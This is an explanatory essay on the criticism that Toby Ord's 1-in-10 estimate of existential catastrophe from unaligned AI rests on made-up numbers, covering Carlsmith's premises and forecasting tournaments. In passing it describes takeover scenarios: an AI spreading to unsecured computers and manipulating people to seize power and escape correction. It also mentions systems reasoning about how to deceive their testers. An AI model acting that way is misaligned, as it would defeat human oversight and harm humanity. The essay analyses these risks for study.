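# The made-up numbers objection to Toby Ord's existential risk estimates

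## How Ord reached 1 in 10

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned artificial intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Critics object that no data, model or track record supports such a number, and that governments should not base policy on it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection most fully in July 2024.

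Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a permanent dystopia in which billions of people went on living would also count. Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which can come long before anyone dies. If an asteroid were on its way, the date would be the last day a deflection mission could have worked. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe within a stated period, here a century.

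Ord's 1 in 10 is a subjective probability, which is a measure of how confident a person is that something will happen, given what that person knows. People can assign a subjective probability to an event that has never happened. Ord's figure is also a point estimate, which is a single number given for an uncertain quantity, without a range.

### The table of risks

Ord gave an estimate for every threat in the book. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a long interview, covers most of them. It appeared in March 2020 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation of which Ord was a trustee. The remaining rows come from *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post by MichaelA, a researcher at Convergence Analysis.

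| Threat | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-caused risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
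| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

AI makes up more than half of the total, so the headline figure of 1 in 6 depends heavily on one row.

The evidence behind the rows of Ord's table varies greatly. Astronomers think they have found all four near-Earth asteroids wider than 10 kilometres, and about 95% of the 920 or so between 1 and 10 kilometres, and have plotted the paths of those they know. For natural hazards as a whole, Ord reasons from the 2,000 centuries that *Homo sapiens* has already survived, which would have been almost impossible if the natural risk were even 1% a century. There is no comparable evidence for AI. Ord told the interviewers that he had tried to keep the scientists' numbers separate from the table, which holds his own subjective estimates. Even the asteroid row involves some judgement,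 because nobody knows whether humanity would survive the impact of a 10-kilometre asteroid.

### Half times a fifth

In the same interview Ord split the AI figure into two factors. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%. If they do, he gave humanity an 80% chance of coming through the transition still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20% chance of losing control:

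0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Ord offered this calculation as a way to look at his 10% estimate, so he may have worked it out after reaching that number.

The first factor, the chance of smarter-than-human AI this century, has outside support. Ord said that a typical AI expert put it at about 50%, and that surveys of the public had produced about the same number. His own knowledge of the field, which began with a first degree in computer science, supported a similar estimate. He thought that anyone with a very different figure would have to justify it.

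The case for the second factor starts by comparing humans with other animals. Humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the Earth's future because of their intelligence and the communication and teamwork that go with it. A more intelligent system would take that advantage away. Ord suggested that it might gain power by spreading to millions of unsecured computers, then paying, threatening or enticing people to act for it in the physical world. He noted that Hitler and Stalin each began as one person and gained control of a significant share of the world's military power by manipulating others.

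The analogy makes a loss of control conceivable, but it doesn't provide a percentage. Ord based his on the views of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on human values. He said they were finding the work extremely difficult and were not that hopeful, so it seemed hard to put the chance of success above 80%. This support is weaker than the support for the first factor. Ord cited no survey of these researchers, and people who choose to work on a danger probably rate it higher than their colleagues do. A reader could also accept that the problem is extremely difficult and still choose 5% or 60%.

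Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that 20% was itself a strong claim, because the disaster would come from people's own actions and nobody would want it. Ord agreed that people would probably refuse to finish the machine or turn it on if the danger were plain to everyone. But he pointed out that states had built nuclear arsenals knowing what the weapons could do, because they had strategic incentives to. He also expected the arguments about AI to stay uncertain, so developers would estimate the danger differently, and those with the lowest estimates would be the ones to go ahead.

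Koehler also asked why someone this unsure should not start with a low number and raise it only on strong evidence. Ord replied that a sceptical starting point may be useful in science, for instance to guard against false positives, but that it is not how a rational person forms beliefs. He instead combined the experts' 50% with some reasonable chance, "somewhere between 5% and 95%", that humans stop being in charge. He conceded that when evidence is this scarce, people who start with different estimates will not all reach the same probability.

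That range affects the total more than anything else in the calculation. If the first factor is 50%, the total is 2.5% when the second factor is 5% and 47.5% when it is 95%. Surveys about when AI will arrive cannot narrow this nineteenfold gap. Ord described his overall estimate as an average over a broad range of possible chances. An even spread between 5% and 95% would average 50% and produce a total of 25%, so for the second factor to average 20%, much more weight must fall near the bottom of the range than near the top. That weighting is a judgement, and someone with the same evidence could choose a different one.

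### Ord's own limits on the figure

Ord warned readers not to take the table's numbers as precise or completely objective, and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI that means roughly 3% to 30%, a narrower range than the 2.5% to 47.5% that follows from the interview. MichaelA found even a factor of 3 surprisingly confident for a topic like this. The error could also be lopsided, since a risk of 1 in 10 could turn out to be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher.

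In conversation, Ord held his estimate even more loosely. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a 2% estimate of AI risk would be "not all that different" from his own. In so uncertain an area, it would not take much evidence to move a person from one to the other, and the sensible actions would be similar. With the first factor at 50%, a total of 2% implies a 4% chance of losing control, just below the bottom of Ord's own range. His argument therefore depends little on the exact figure of 10%. He was prepared to defend the claim that the risk amounts to some percentage points, which a critic who puts it at 1 in 10,000 would reject.

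Ord also did not think the book's evidence would compel readers to accept his numbers. He included them because readers would want to know what he thought, and because he felt that leaving them out would be almost irresponsible. Other forecasters have since taken this defence much further.

Ord's 1 in 10 covers more than extinction. He said a system that went badly wrong might well keep people alive, perhaps because humans are the most interesting thing within its reach, but it would use them for its own goal and their future would shrink. His estimates also allow for humanity's response, since he expected near misses and clearer signs of danger to push people into action. If the world instead carried on with "business as usual", mostly ignoring the risks, his total would be about 1 in 3 rather than 1 in 6. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people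 will probably remove. He gave this adjustment only for the total, not for AI separately, and admitted that "business as usual" is hard to define.

It is also unclear what "unaligned AI" covers. MichaelA listed five things it could include, such as systems that seize power for their own ends, well-meaning systems that make catastrophic mistakes, and obedient systems with a malicious owner. Ord's chapter focuses on AI seizing power and mentions misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future as other threats. If the 1 in 10 excludes those other threats, his estimate for AI as a whole would have to be higher.

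### Statements since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed the risks but gave no new numbers. He had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and he thought none of the risks had changed by that much. He said that climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and he called the picture for AI mixed.

Much had changed between the book and that verdict. When Ord wrote the book, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games by trial and error, and his main scenario was about such agents. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn by predicting human text. They are not agents by default, so the scenario no longer applied directly, and their training text contains a vast amount about human values. Ord said the remaining problem was to make the models care about those values. But he feared that the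 race between Microsoft and Google would push AI laboratories into riskier releases. Government interest had also grown quickly, with an American executive order and an international summit in Britain, and he counted that as good news.

A critic can fairly object that Ord kept the same estimate although the scenario behind it changed. Ord answers that some of the changes raised the risk and others lowered it. He also rounds to the nearest factor of 10, so the estimate stays at 1 in 10 for any risk between about 3% and 32%.

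In 2025, 80,000 Hours asked Ord whether his estimate of 1 in 10 had gone up or down, and he said, "I'm not sure." He called the turn to language models an unplanned gift, and repeated his worry that companies would cut corners to win the race. That November, in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Within Reason*, he said the case for existential risk from AI was "certainly less speculative now" than in 2020, though still contentious among experts. By then one of his reasons for comfort had weakened, because developers had gone back to trial-and-error training, this time on top of language models. Ord thought this was making the systems more like agents again, including some that reasoned about how to deceive their testers. He said he did not know which of four routes to disaster posed the most risk: takeover by an AI, takeover by people using AI, AI-assisted weapons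 such as engineered viruses, or a gradual loss of human power.

The clearest reason to revise the old calculation is that the experts whose views supported its first factor have changed their minds. Ord collected the evidence in his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5 in five years. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, and the expected wait shortened by about 30% in that year. Ord cites Ege Erdil as a good example of someone who expects a long wait, and Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

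Ord's own median in the essay is 2038 for AI that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance that such AI takes longer, so he now gives it about a 90% chance of arriving within a century. This threshold is close enough to compare with the one he used in 2020, something more intelligent than humanity, though the two differ slightly.

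If the first factor rises from 50% to 90% and the second stays at 20%, the product rises from 10% to 18%. To keep the total at 10%, Ord would have to lower his estimate of the chance of losing control from 20% to about 11%. His remarks about language models suggest a lower second factor, but his remarks about racing suggest a higher one. The researchers in the Grace surveys would give a lower first factor than Ord does, since their combined forecasts have 80% intervals that stretch from years to centuries. Either way, the published figure could stay the same, because a risk of 18% still rounds to 1 in 10.

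## Whether any method can support the number

Ord split his 1 in 10 estimate into the chance that smarter-than-human AI arrives this century and the chance that people then lose control of it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) don't discuss his book, but they ask how anyone could justify such a figure to a sceptic. They see only three ways: counting past cases, working from a model, or relying on personal judgement. They argue that AI has no suitable past cases and no adequate model, so personal judgements of the risk are guesses.

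They largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they accept AI risk forecasts as an academic exercise or an aid to private decisions. But they object to governments relying on current forecasts, because they think a state should be able to explain its reasons to the public. Better evidence could change their minds, though they don't expect it soon.

### Past cases and models

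Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class of similar drivers, perhaps everyone in the same city, or everyone of the same age with the same type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that choosing the class always takes some intuition. The choice does little harm when the past cases closely resemble the new one. Switching datasets might change an estimate of accident risk by 20%, which insurers can absorb. Choosing a class is harder in politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

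For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Ord's comparison of humans with other animals has the same problem, and it provides only one case. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) shares Ord's concern but finds the comparison far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. People will also shape much of how AI systems turn out, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

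A good enough model can support a probability without past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from Conan Doyle, in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. Everything except the jewel's location is predictable, so he can calculate the probability. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of calculations that estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need. These rest on the assumptions that it would need about as much as a human brain, and that the brain's computing power is a particular figure. Even if both assumptions hold, the result bears only on when such AI might arrive, not on the chance of losing control of it.

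Narayanan and Kapoor take forecasts of AI milestones more seriously, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But "more intelligent than humanity" is a vague milestone. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it mattered little for policy.

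The survey evidence in Ord's book has a similar weakness, even though it supports the better-supported half of his calculation. The answers depended on how the question was worded, as he reported in a footnote. When the surveyors asked AI researchers about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the average researcher gave a 50% chance by 2061. When they asked a smaller group about machines that could do every occupation, the date was 2138, which is beyond the century that Ord's estimate covers.

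### Asteroids and survival

Asteroid risk is an example of a well-supported estimate. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts, and impacts become rarer with size in a regular way, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than anyone has seen. Researchers can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and destroy farming worldwide. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of being hit by a 10-kilometre asteroid is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. For the next hundred years it is at most about a hundredth of that, because none of the asteroids that astronomers have tracked will hit the Earth. Anyone can check how much these observations changed the estimate.

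The limit on natural extinction needs even less theory. If the risk were 1% a century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be

0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002

or about 2 in a billion. At 1 in 2,000 a century, the chance of surviving would be about 37%, so humanity's record is no surprise. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 a century. The argument covers every natural hazard, including those nobody has discovered, provided that the risk has not been rising.

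Neither method works for AI. A long list of small AI accidents would not supply the missing curve, because no known law connects the number of small failures with the chance of a global one. The record of survival does not help either, since almost all of those 2,000 centuries passed without computers. AI research began about 70 years ago, and if the risk had been 10% a century throughout, the chance of surviving those years would be about 93%. The danger Ord describes also comes from systems more capable than any that existed in that time.

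### How researchers estimate other existential risks

Ord's reliance on judgement is normal in this field. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They found that 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

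They also graded each method on a scale from very low to high. An individual's opinion scored low to medium for rigour and very low for handling uncertainty. Surveys that average many opinions scored medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty. They gave the top grades to large scientific models that researchers had adapted to study catastrophes, such as climate models. Nobody has a comparable model of AI, and the chance of losing control, the weaker half of Ord's calculation, rests mostly on individual opinion.

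Estimates based on data still involve judgement, though. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza causes a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment fails, yet they differed by a factor of more than 10 million. Another researcher, estimating the risk of nuclear war, openly selected evidence so as not to appear alarmist. A critic who rejects Ord's number for lack of data would have to be equally suspicious of some of these data-based numbers.

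Beard and colleagues want researchers to keep estimating, but with better procedures such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of what the others wrote, and then revise. They think this would improve on the loose surveys common in work on AI. They also fault researchers for publishing precise figures without explaining their reasoning or saying how unsure they are. Ord gives an error range, but he wrote in the book that his numbers draw on more than its chapters contain, so a reader cannot reconstruct them from the text.

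The review also raises a problem for arguments from survival. If humans had gone extinct in an earlier century, nobody would be here to notice, so any living observer will find a record of survival, however high the risk was.

The same effect weakens a common argument against high estimates. Critics of *The Precipice* have argued that new predictions of the end of the world deserve suspicion because so many past ones failed. But if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to count it, so the record could only contain failures. The record is more informative about predicted collapses of civilisation, which would have left survivors. Even then, someone has to decide whether a warning about AI is similar enough to past prophecies to be grouped with them.

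### Six steps to 5%

Carlsmith's report comes closest to the model that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on existential risk. He divides the argument for the danger into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments, about the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their answers.

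| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford powerful AI that plans and understands how power works | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
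| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

The product for Carlsmith is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Without Carlsmith's first premise, the probabilities of the other five multiply to about 8%. The result is the figure most comparable to Ord's 20% chance of losing control, although Carlsmith's deadline is earlier and he counts only AI that seeks power.

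The rules of probability justify multiplying the six values together, but they don't determine what the values are. Most of the inputs to the asteroid calculation are measurements, whereas Carlsmith's are his own judgements, and he says he hasn't thought very much about the last one. When he tried low and high values, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10%, without publishing new values for the premises. Small changes would be enough, since values of 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% for the first five premises would give 10.4%.

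The number of premises can also affect the estimate. Carlsmith notes that people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge a later one. He checked his answer with a three-premise version, which also came to about 5%, but he had tried to make the two versions agree.

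An exchange about Ord's book shows how much an estimate can depend on the way a risk is divided into steps. One critic split the AI risk into four steps, gave them probabilities of 50%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and got 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. The critic had accepted Ord's 50% chance that the AI in question arrives, so the whole difference came from the later steps. A reader who disagreed gave the same four steps different probabilities and got about 1%. When that reader merged the two middle steps, to allow for many AI systems acting together instead of one, the answer rose to about 8%.

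So Carlsmith's calculation does not meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a model. But it shows where people disagree, which a single number cannot. The superforecasters gave higher values than Carlsmith for the first three premises and lower ones for the last three. They thought dangerous AI more likely than he did, but thought it much less likely that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would grow into a permanent loss of control. They also doubted that such a loss would always be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this last question as largely ethical, so that skill at forecasting matters less.

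The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their estimates for the separate parts. Some of this gap may come from multiplying group medians, which Beard and colleagues warn can give a very different answer from the median of each person's total. But the gap also means that splitting the question did not settle what the superforecasters' number was.

### Where to start when evidence is scarce

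If the evidence cannot fix the number, the starting probability matters more. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), a critic of the case for prioritising existential risk, argues in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that bold claims about the long-term future should start with very low probabilities. He complains that when critics call such a claim implausible and poorly supported, its defenders often reply that it must deserve at least 1%, which is enough when the stakes are so high. Thorstad answers that anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, such as a dictator named Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time, and that nobody would give this scenario 1%. He argues that rival predictions about the future cannot all come true, so most must have very low probabilities, and anyone who assigns a higher one needs an argument for it.

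Thorstad mainly criticizes the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell and a blogger, not Ord. Yetter-Chappell replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works, and that the invented scenarios are much less credible than the claims he was defending.

The complaint applies only partly to Ord, who gives arguments. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would be much less concerned without the comparison between humans and other species, or the argument that an AI pursuing a fixed goal would have reasons to deceive people and take control from them. These arguments distinguish his scenario from Carol's dictatorship, but they don't produce a percentage.

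Ord rejects a starting point near zero because he sees no reason to assume that people are almost certain to stay in charge. He is right that a very low number also needs support, but Thorstad has offered a reason for his. Their dispute depends on how the event is described. A probability near zero looks arbitrary if the only options are that humans keep control or lose it, but a low probability looks natural if the event is a long story in which AI systems seek power, escape correction and rule permanently, since that is one of many possible stories. Carlsmith is drawn to the second description. He calls his own scenario "a very specific way things could go" and suspects that visions of this type are generally wrong.

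Ord had given a more formal argument against very low estimates twelve years before the book. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. Then

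P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals.

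A sceptic who puts AI risk at 1 in a million has to be extremely sure of the reasoning. If there is a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, the total risk is about 1 in 2,000. But the 1% has no more data behind it than Ord's 20%. If it is replaced with 1 in 100,000, the total falls to about 1 in 700,000. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the risk if the reasoning is wrong is generally the hardest term to estimate, and that no argument can fully allow for its own failure. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same fact against forecasters, arguing that since no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, a forecaster who allows for that chance must end up guessing.

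The formula also lowers extremely high estimates, but it usually changes moderate ones much less. If Ord's reasoning had a 50% chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case were 1%, his 10% estimate would fall to 5.5%, which is still within the factor of 3 he allows.

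## What forecasting records show

A forecaster's track record might support Ord's number even if neither past cases nor a model can. People rely on a weather forecaster whose predictions usually come true, and they don't ask to see the calculations. Tetlock tested political forecasters in the same way, by asking for measurable predictions with a deadline and waiting to see whether they came true. The economics writer Tim Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that this method is little use for a prediction that everyone will die. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Researchers have instead scored forecasters on nearer events and checked whether the accurate ones hold different views about extinction from the less accurate ones.

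### The 2022 tournament

The largest such exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, with Tetlock among the organisers. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. They answered 172 questions, some with deadlines as late as 2100. They worked in teams to refine their forecasts and reasons over four stages, and the institute paid bonuses to people whose reasoning persuaded others.

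Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A fall in the population to below 5,000 counted as extinction. Both groups in the tournament also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

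People within each group disagreed widely too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the middle half of the AI experts' extinction estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter gave numbers too close to zero to see on the institute's chart. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question.

These figures are not directly comparable with Ord's 1 in 10. He estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction, and his estimate runs to 2120, while the tournament's questions stop at 2100. The question about the death of 10% of humanity doesn't match his definition either. Ord would not count a war that killed that many people if the survivors recovered. He would count a permanent AI takeover that killed no one, which the tournament's questions don't cover. An expert could therefore consistently give 3% for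 extinction and 10% for existential catastrophe.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up that did cover existential catastrophe. The institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed. The worried group, all of them experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Ord's figure of 10% is half the worried group's estimate and about 80 times the sceptics'.

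Four months of paid argument hardly changed participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little fear of being embarrassed by events. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits the second explanation.

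The superforecasters were still concerned about the risk from AI despite their low estimates. When the institute asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Selection and rewards

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that these forecasters lean towards high numbers. Many researchers enter AI because they believe it can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. In AI safety, stating a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. The hobby forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI.

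The tournament partly supports this. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Such selection is a reason to discount the experts' 3% estimate, though nobody knows by how much.

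The wording of a question can matter even more. In a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view. But even an effect a hundredth as large as the one in the public survey would exceed the gap between the two groups.

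The institute also needed a way to reward forecasts about 2050 or 2100, which it couldn't score in time to pay the forecasters. It used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest guesses earned the best scores. The idea is that careful people will converge on the truth, so the best way to predict their forecasts is to look for the truth too. In earlier trials, including one on the effects of Covid-19 policies, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

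The best scorers in the XPT gave lower risks. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. This is weak evidence for the low estimates because the scores measured how well participants predicted other people's forecasts. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts, and the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts together, so some of their advantage may come from familiarity with each other's views.

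Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method assumes extra effort brings people closer to the truth. When there is little evidence to find, a participant may do better by copying a well-known number. The 2022 medians are now public, so later forecasters can copy those.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The institute scored the forecasts that September and described the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts on the relevant subject were almost equally accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

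Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to four AI results that later occurred, and experts 24.6%. Three of the results came from tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

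How bad a mistake that was depends on the scoring rule, the formula that grades probability forecasts once the outcomes are known. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the Olympiad, the penalties are:

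Brier: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 for superforecasters, (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84 for experts

Logarithmic: −ln 0.023 ≈ 3.8 for superforecasters, −ln 0.086 ≈ 2.5 for experts

The logarithmic rule separates the two groups more sharply because it punishes confident mistakes more.

The experts were not better at forecasting technology in general. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and the experts were further off. They predicted a 2024 price of $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The AI and climate experts were different people, but both expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

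Individual forecasters of either type also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it did not clearly beat the formula.

The result that matters most for Ord's estimate is that people who did well on the 38 questions held much the same views about long-term risk as people who did badly. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

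Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who took the estimates seriously should prefer the superforecasters', because experts had done worse than trained forecasters in earlier research. The XPT results weaken that argument, since the experts did about as well as the superforecasters overall and better on AI. But Ord's supporters can't use the scores to promote the experts' higher estimate either, because accurate forecasters were not more worried. If track records don't favour either side, Narayanan and Kapoor's broader complaint still applies, because a government has no way to choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

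The mistakes about AI progress mostly affect the first half of Ord's calculation, the chance that smarter-than-human AI arrives. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the extinction risk on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or change the world as profoundly, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure. Most of their disagreement was therefore about what happens once such systems exist, and none of the 38 answers bears directly on that.

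Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) reviewed predictions from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and AI experts had underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI has since solved one. The previous year, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues 2025) had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

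### Estimates from 2026

That panel, known as LEAP, is the institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. It published their answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and compared them with forecasts by four leading AI models in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

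| Median chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity or more | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

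The panel's 5% by 2100 is less than half the XPT experts' figure, although AI advanced faster than either XPT group expected. The two projects recruited different people, and that could explain the lower figure as easily as new evidence could. The difference therefore doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention because one of the models matched superforecasters on the institute's standard test in July 2026. But the models are trained on human writing, which includes much argument about p(doom), so their agreement with the XPT experts is weak confirmation. Their estimates for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

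Superforecasters' views of AI have moved towards the experts'. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared ratings of AI's impact by 2040 that the same people gave nine months apart, on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. So people whom arguments did not persuade in 2022 may still change their views in response to events, at least on a question about impact rather than extinction.

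About 1,700 people have answered jzima's Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). In November 2025, their combined estimate of the chance of extinction from all causes was 1%. They gave a 35% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. Metaculus forecasters also expect powerful AI soon. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the forecasters' median date for AI able to do all economically valuable work was 2032.

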